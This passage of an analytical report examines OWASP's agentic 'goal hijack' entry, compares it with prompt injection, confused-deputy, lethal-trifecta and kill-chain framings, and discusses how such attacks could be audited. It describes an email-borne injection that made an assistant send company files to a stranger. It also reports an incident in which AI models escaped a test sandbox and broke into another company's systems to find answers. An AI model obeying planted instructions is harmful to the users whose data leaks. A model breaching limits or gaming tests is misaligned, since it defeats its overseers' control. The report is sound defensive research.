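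Under this scheme, most of what OWASP calls goal hijack would count as prompt injection. The email attack in Sotiropoulos's slides works because the model follows an instruction hidden in data, which defines the injection class. The goal class is closer to gradual drift, since Truong-Le and colleagues describe attacks in which seemingly valid steps add up to a malicious result. The injection class contains 57 attacks from 38 papers, while the goal class contains 11 from four. These counts measure what researchers have studied rather than what attackers do, but they suggest that the part of ASI01 that differs most from ordinary prompt injection also has the least research behind it.

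Giving each attack a single label proved workable but not easy. Two coders agreed on the class of 79% of the attacks that both had recorded. Each also recorded many attacks that the other had not, so this figure excludes disagreements about what counted as a separate attack.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two approaches. It separates the places where an attacker's influence enters an agent from those where the damage shows, and puts goal hijacking in the second group. An analyst would then record a planted email as the entry point and a hijacked goal as the effect. This agrees with Adversa AI's view that prompt injection is a technique and goal hijack an outcome, and it allows analysts to use both labels without counting one attack twice.

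Other researchers compare their work against OWASP's lists. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents, reports that its catalogue of risks covers six of the ten agentic entries and eight of the seventeen threats in the older document. These figures show buyers which risks the designers considered, but don't measure how many attacks the guardrail stops. A product could include all ten entries in its catalogue and still miss most hijacks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) also uses the agentic documents as a reference, and summarises ASI01 as goal hijacking "through prompt injection and indirect manipulation".

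These papers show that people can use the list to organise their work, but a catalogue or a coverage table can't show whether a company that follows ASI01's advice suffers fewer hijacks than one that follows LLM01's. The evidence on safeguards in general is not encouraging. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack, and nobody had tested the link in 382 of them (58%). They rated the protection as strong in only 32 of the 278 tested links.

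### Other ways to describe the attack

OWASP describes these attacks by their effect on an agent's goals. Other descriptions focus on the agent's authority, its access or the stages of the attack, and each leads defenders to look in a different place.

The idea of the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, is much older than language models, and the NCSC has applied it to prompt injection. The idea fits EchoLeak well. The stranger who sent the email had no right to read the company's files, but Copilot had the employee's access to them, and the attack used that access on the stranger's behalf. An analyst can recognize this misuse without asking whether Copilot had a goal or whether its plan changed.

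For defence, the description suggests that an action should never carry more authority than the person who caused it has. This is difficult when a model reads the user's request and a stranger's email together, because the application can't tell which of them caused a given tool call. The practical answer is to limit the authority of any agent that reads outside text. OWASP likewise blames the lack of separation between data and instructions, and recommends least privilege. It also uses the term, but Sotiropoulos's slides place it under identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), with an example in which a powerful access token leaks to a less privileged agent. A reader who looks only at ASI01 could miss that the idea also explains prompt injection well.

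Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, outside content and a way to send data out is easier to apply than the goal hijack entry. Help Net Security describes Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" as turning the trifecta into a policy under which an agent may have two of the three without supervision but needs a person in the loop to have all three.

A buyer can check most of this from a list of an agent's tools and data sources, without watching it work or deciding what its goal is. The remedy is also close to OWASP's principle of least agency, since it restricts what an agent can do before any attack happens. But the trifecta covers only data theft, while ASI01 also covers serious harm that doesn't involve sending anything out, such as an agent deleting a folder after reading a planted note. The trifecta also doesn't help identify which actions have gone wrong when an agent legitimately needs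 all three properties, which an intent check tries to do.

The researchers Ben Nassi, Bruce Schneier and Oleg Brodt describe such attacks as "promptware", a form of malware written as prompts. They divide the attack into a "kill chain", a series of stages that a defender can interrupt. Prompt injection is only the way in, and later stages include making the attack persist and spreading it to other systems. Truong-Le and colleagues use a similar sequence of six stages:

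1. The attacker places the content, for example in a web page or a tool's description.
2. The agent comes across it.
3. The model takes it as an instruction, as evidence or as coming from an authority.
4. The agent acts on it.
5. The effect persists or spreads.
6. The defenders detect the attack, contain it and recover.

In this sequence, a hijacked goal belongs mainly to the third stage. If the attacker's text also reaches memory, OWASP would record a second risk (ASI06), while in a kill chain this would be a later stage of the same attack. In both staged descriptions and ASI01, an attack can extend well beyond one bad answer. The staged version is better for investigating an incident because it prompts a search for what came before and after the hijack. It also makes gaps in the defence easier to notice. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 247 are meant to keep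 attacks out and only two deal with recovery.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, keeps OWASP's focus on purpose but defines purpose more carefully. It proposes intent as a new security domain and defines an agent's intent as the relationship between its assigned objective, its constraints and the actions it selects over time. It also separates five layers of intent: what the maker designed the agent to do, why the organisation deployed it, what someone in the user's role may request, what the user wants, and what the agent chose to do.

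These layers help clarify whose goal counts, which OWASP's definitions leave open. When a customer tells a support chatbot to query private data, the agent follows the user's intent but breaks the limits on what a customer may request. In the email attack, the agent departs from the user's intent. Both are divergences between layers, and the security team can see at once which layers differ.

Forrester's approach also covers cases without a hijack. The firm cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, while pursuing a test's objective, escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. ASI01 would not apply because no outsider had changed the models' objective, but Forrester's definition applies because the models violated the constraints on how to pursue it. Forrester shares OWASP's principle of least agency, though its public summary doesn't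 mention OWASP.

One of Forrester's recommendations needs care because it compares an agent's reasoning to a stack trace, the record of which parts of a program were running when it failed. The system that runs the program produces a stack trace, whereas the model writes the agent's reasoning, possibly after reading an attacker's message, and may repeat the attacker's justification. Logs of tool calls are more reliable evidence of what happened.

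### Can anyone audit a goal hijack?

Cisco published one of the more pointed criticisms in the same month as the top ten. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits OWASP's two AI lists with turning scattered research into accessible, testable categories, but says the lists lack detail on how attacks appear in practice and are "difficult to operationalize" as controls. Cisco had a reason to point out gaps in other frameworks because it was presenting its own. But the company was not hostile to OWASP's project, since a Cisco researcher, Hyrum Anderson, sat on its review board and endorsed the list.

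The objection is fair for ASI01. An auditor can check whether a company encrypts its backups, but "the attacker must not be able to alter the agent's decision pathways" doesn't specify what to examine or what result would count as a failure. OWASP could reply that a top ten is meant to raise awareness, as it says of its web list. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues also announced an adoption challenge that offers organisations "recognition, certification", which weakens that reply because any meaningful certificate would need criteria that an assessor can check.

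*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) shows what such a criterion could look like. It records an agent's run as a graph whose points are goals, pieces of context, reasoning, decisions and actions, and whose arrows show what led to what. An auditor investigating ASI01 starts at a goal and checks three conditions. The goal must depart from the original prompt or widen the task. Tracing the arrows backwards must lead to an untrusted input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent, and tracing them forwards must show that the changed goal drove the agent's later decisions and actions.

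The email attack meets all three conditions because the goal of sending a copy is not in the user's request, comes from a stranger's message, and leads the agent to send the email. The rule would also exclude a legitimate change of mind, because the new goal would come from the user.

The rule is narrower than OWASP's definition. If an attacker falsifies a fact and the agent continues with its original task, as in agent data injection, no goal has changed and the first condition fails. If the attacker is the user and "the original prompt" means the user's request, a direct injection also falls outside the rule, because it can't depart from that request. The rule also requires a separate record of the agent's goals, which simple agents don't keep, and a judgment about whether a goal departs from the request. An auditor could apply it consistently to clear cases but would still have to argue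 about requests such as "sort out the catering".

OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is an early-stage project that turns known abuse cases, including goal hijack, into tests that developers can rerun whenever they change a prompt, model or tool. The tests would catch an update that makes an agent vulnerable again to an attack it used to resist. Because they rely on known cases, passing them is weaker evidence that an agent can resist an attacker who adapts to the defence.

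Attacks that last beyond one session are another gap. *Bad Memory* (2026) observes that OWASP's agentic top ten focuses mainly on attacks within a session and offers no method for testing whether an attack survives into later ones. The list does cover memory poisoning in a separate entry. But a tester who plants an instruction and sees nothing wrong during one task could pass an agent that has saved the instruction for a later session.

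Reporting deadlines make the audit problem more urgent. Help Net Security notes that DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, gives firms four hours to report a major incident, and the wider NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours. Tracing an action back to a planted sentence may take much longer. A firm would do better to report what the agent did first, then add goal hijack as the cause once it has the evidence.

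### Commercial interest and the language of goals

Vendors helped write the list, praised it, and now sell products they say address it, so a reader may reasonably suspect that it favours risks those products can detect. Zenity, which already had ties to the ASI01 entry and the review board, hosted the webinar for the 2026 review.

The vendors' commercial interest is a poor reason to dismiss the list, because they have much of the expertise and OWASP's most reliable advice, such as removing unnecessary tools or having a person confirm payments, doesn't require buying anything. The critics have interests too. Cisco promotes its own framework, Forrester sells the full version of its research, and the incident registry was written by employees of a company that sells agent security. Commercial interest does justify asking for independent tests of the controls that the list would help vendors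 sell, such as drift monitoring and intent checks. OWASP has announced a partnership with LASR, a British laboratory for AI security research, to turn research into working protections, and this could help supply those tests.

The word "goal" can also suggest that software wants something. One of the launch endorsements calls the list a "code of conduct" for "digital employees", but OWASP wrote it for the people who build and run agents, not for the agents themselves. A manager who thinks of a hijacked agent as a disloyal employee would naturally instruct it more firmly, and a firmer system prompt is one of the weaker defences.

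Sotiropoulos is aware of the risk. In his slides, he puts "deceptive" in quotation marks when discussing agents' behaviour and adds that this is "not a Terminator Movie". Talk of goals is also convenient shorthand, and hard to avoid when describing a program that chooses its own steps. Forrester's definition shows that such talk needn't imply a mind, because a person can write down and compare an objective, a set of constraints and a series of actions.

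The shorthand causes trouble mainly in incident reports, where readers of "The agent's goal was hijacked" have to guess what happened. They would know what to look for in the logs and which permission to remove if the report instead said, "The agent sent the thread to an outside address that appeared only in a stranger's email."

The list may also age quickly, as a short critique on Felipe Penha's website points out, though the critique agrees that agents needed their own list. OWASP revises its lists, and a new edition of the agentic one could draw on the incidents collected since December 2025, but OWASP would first have to decide how to classify an attack that fits several entries.
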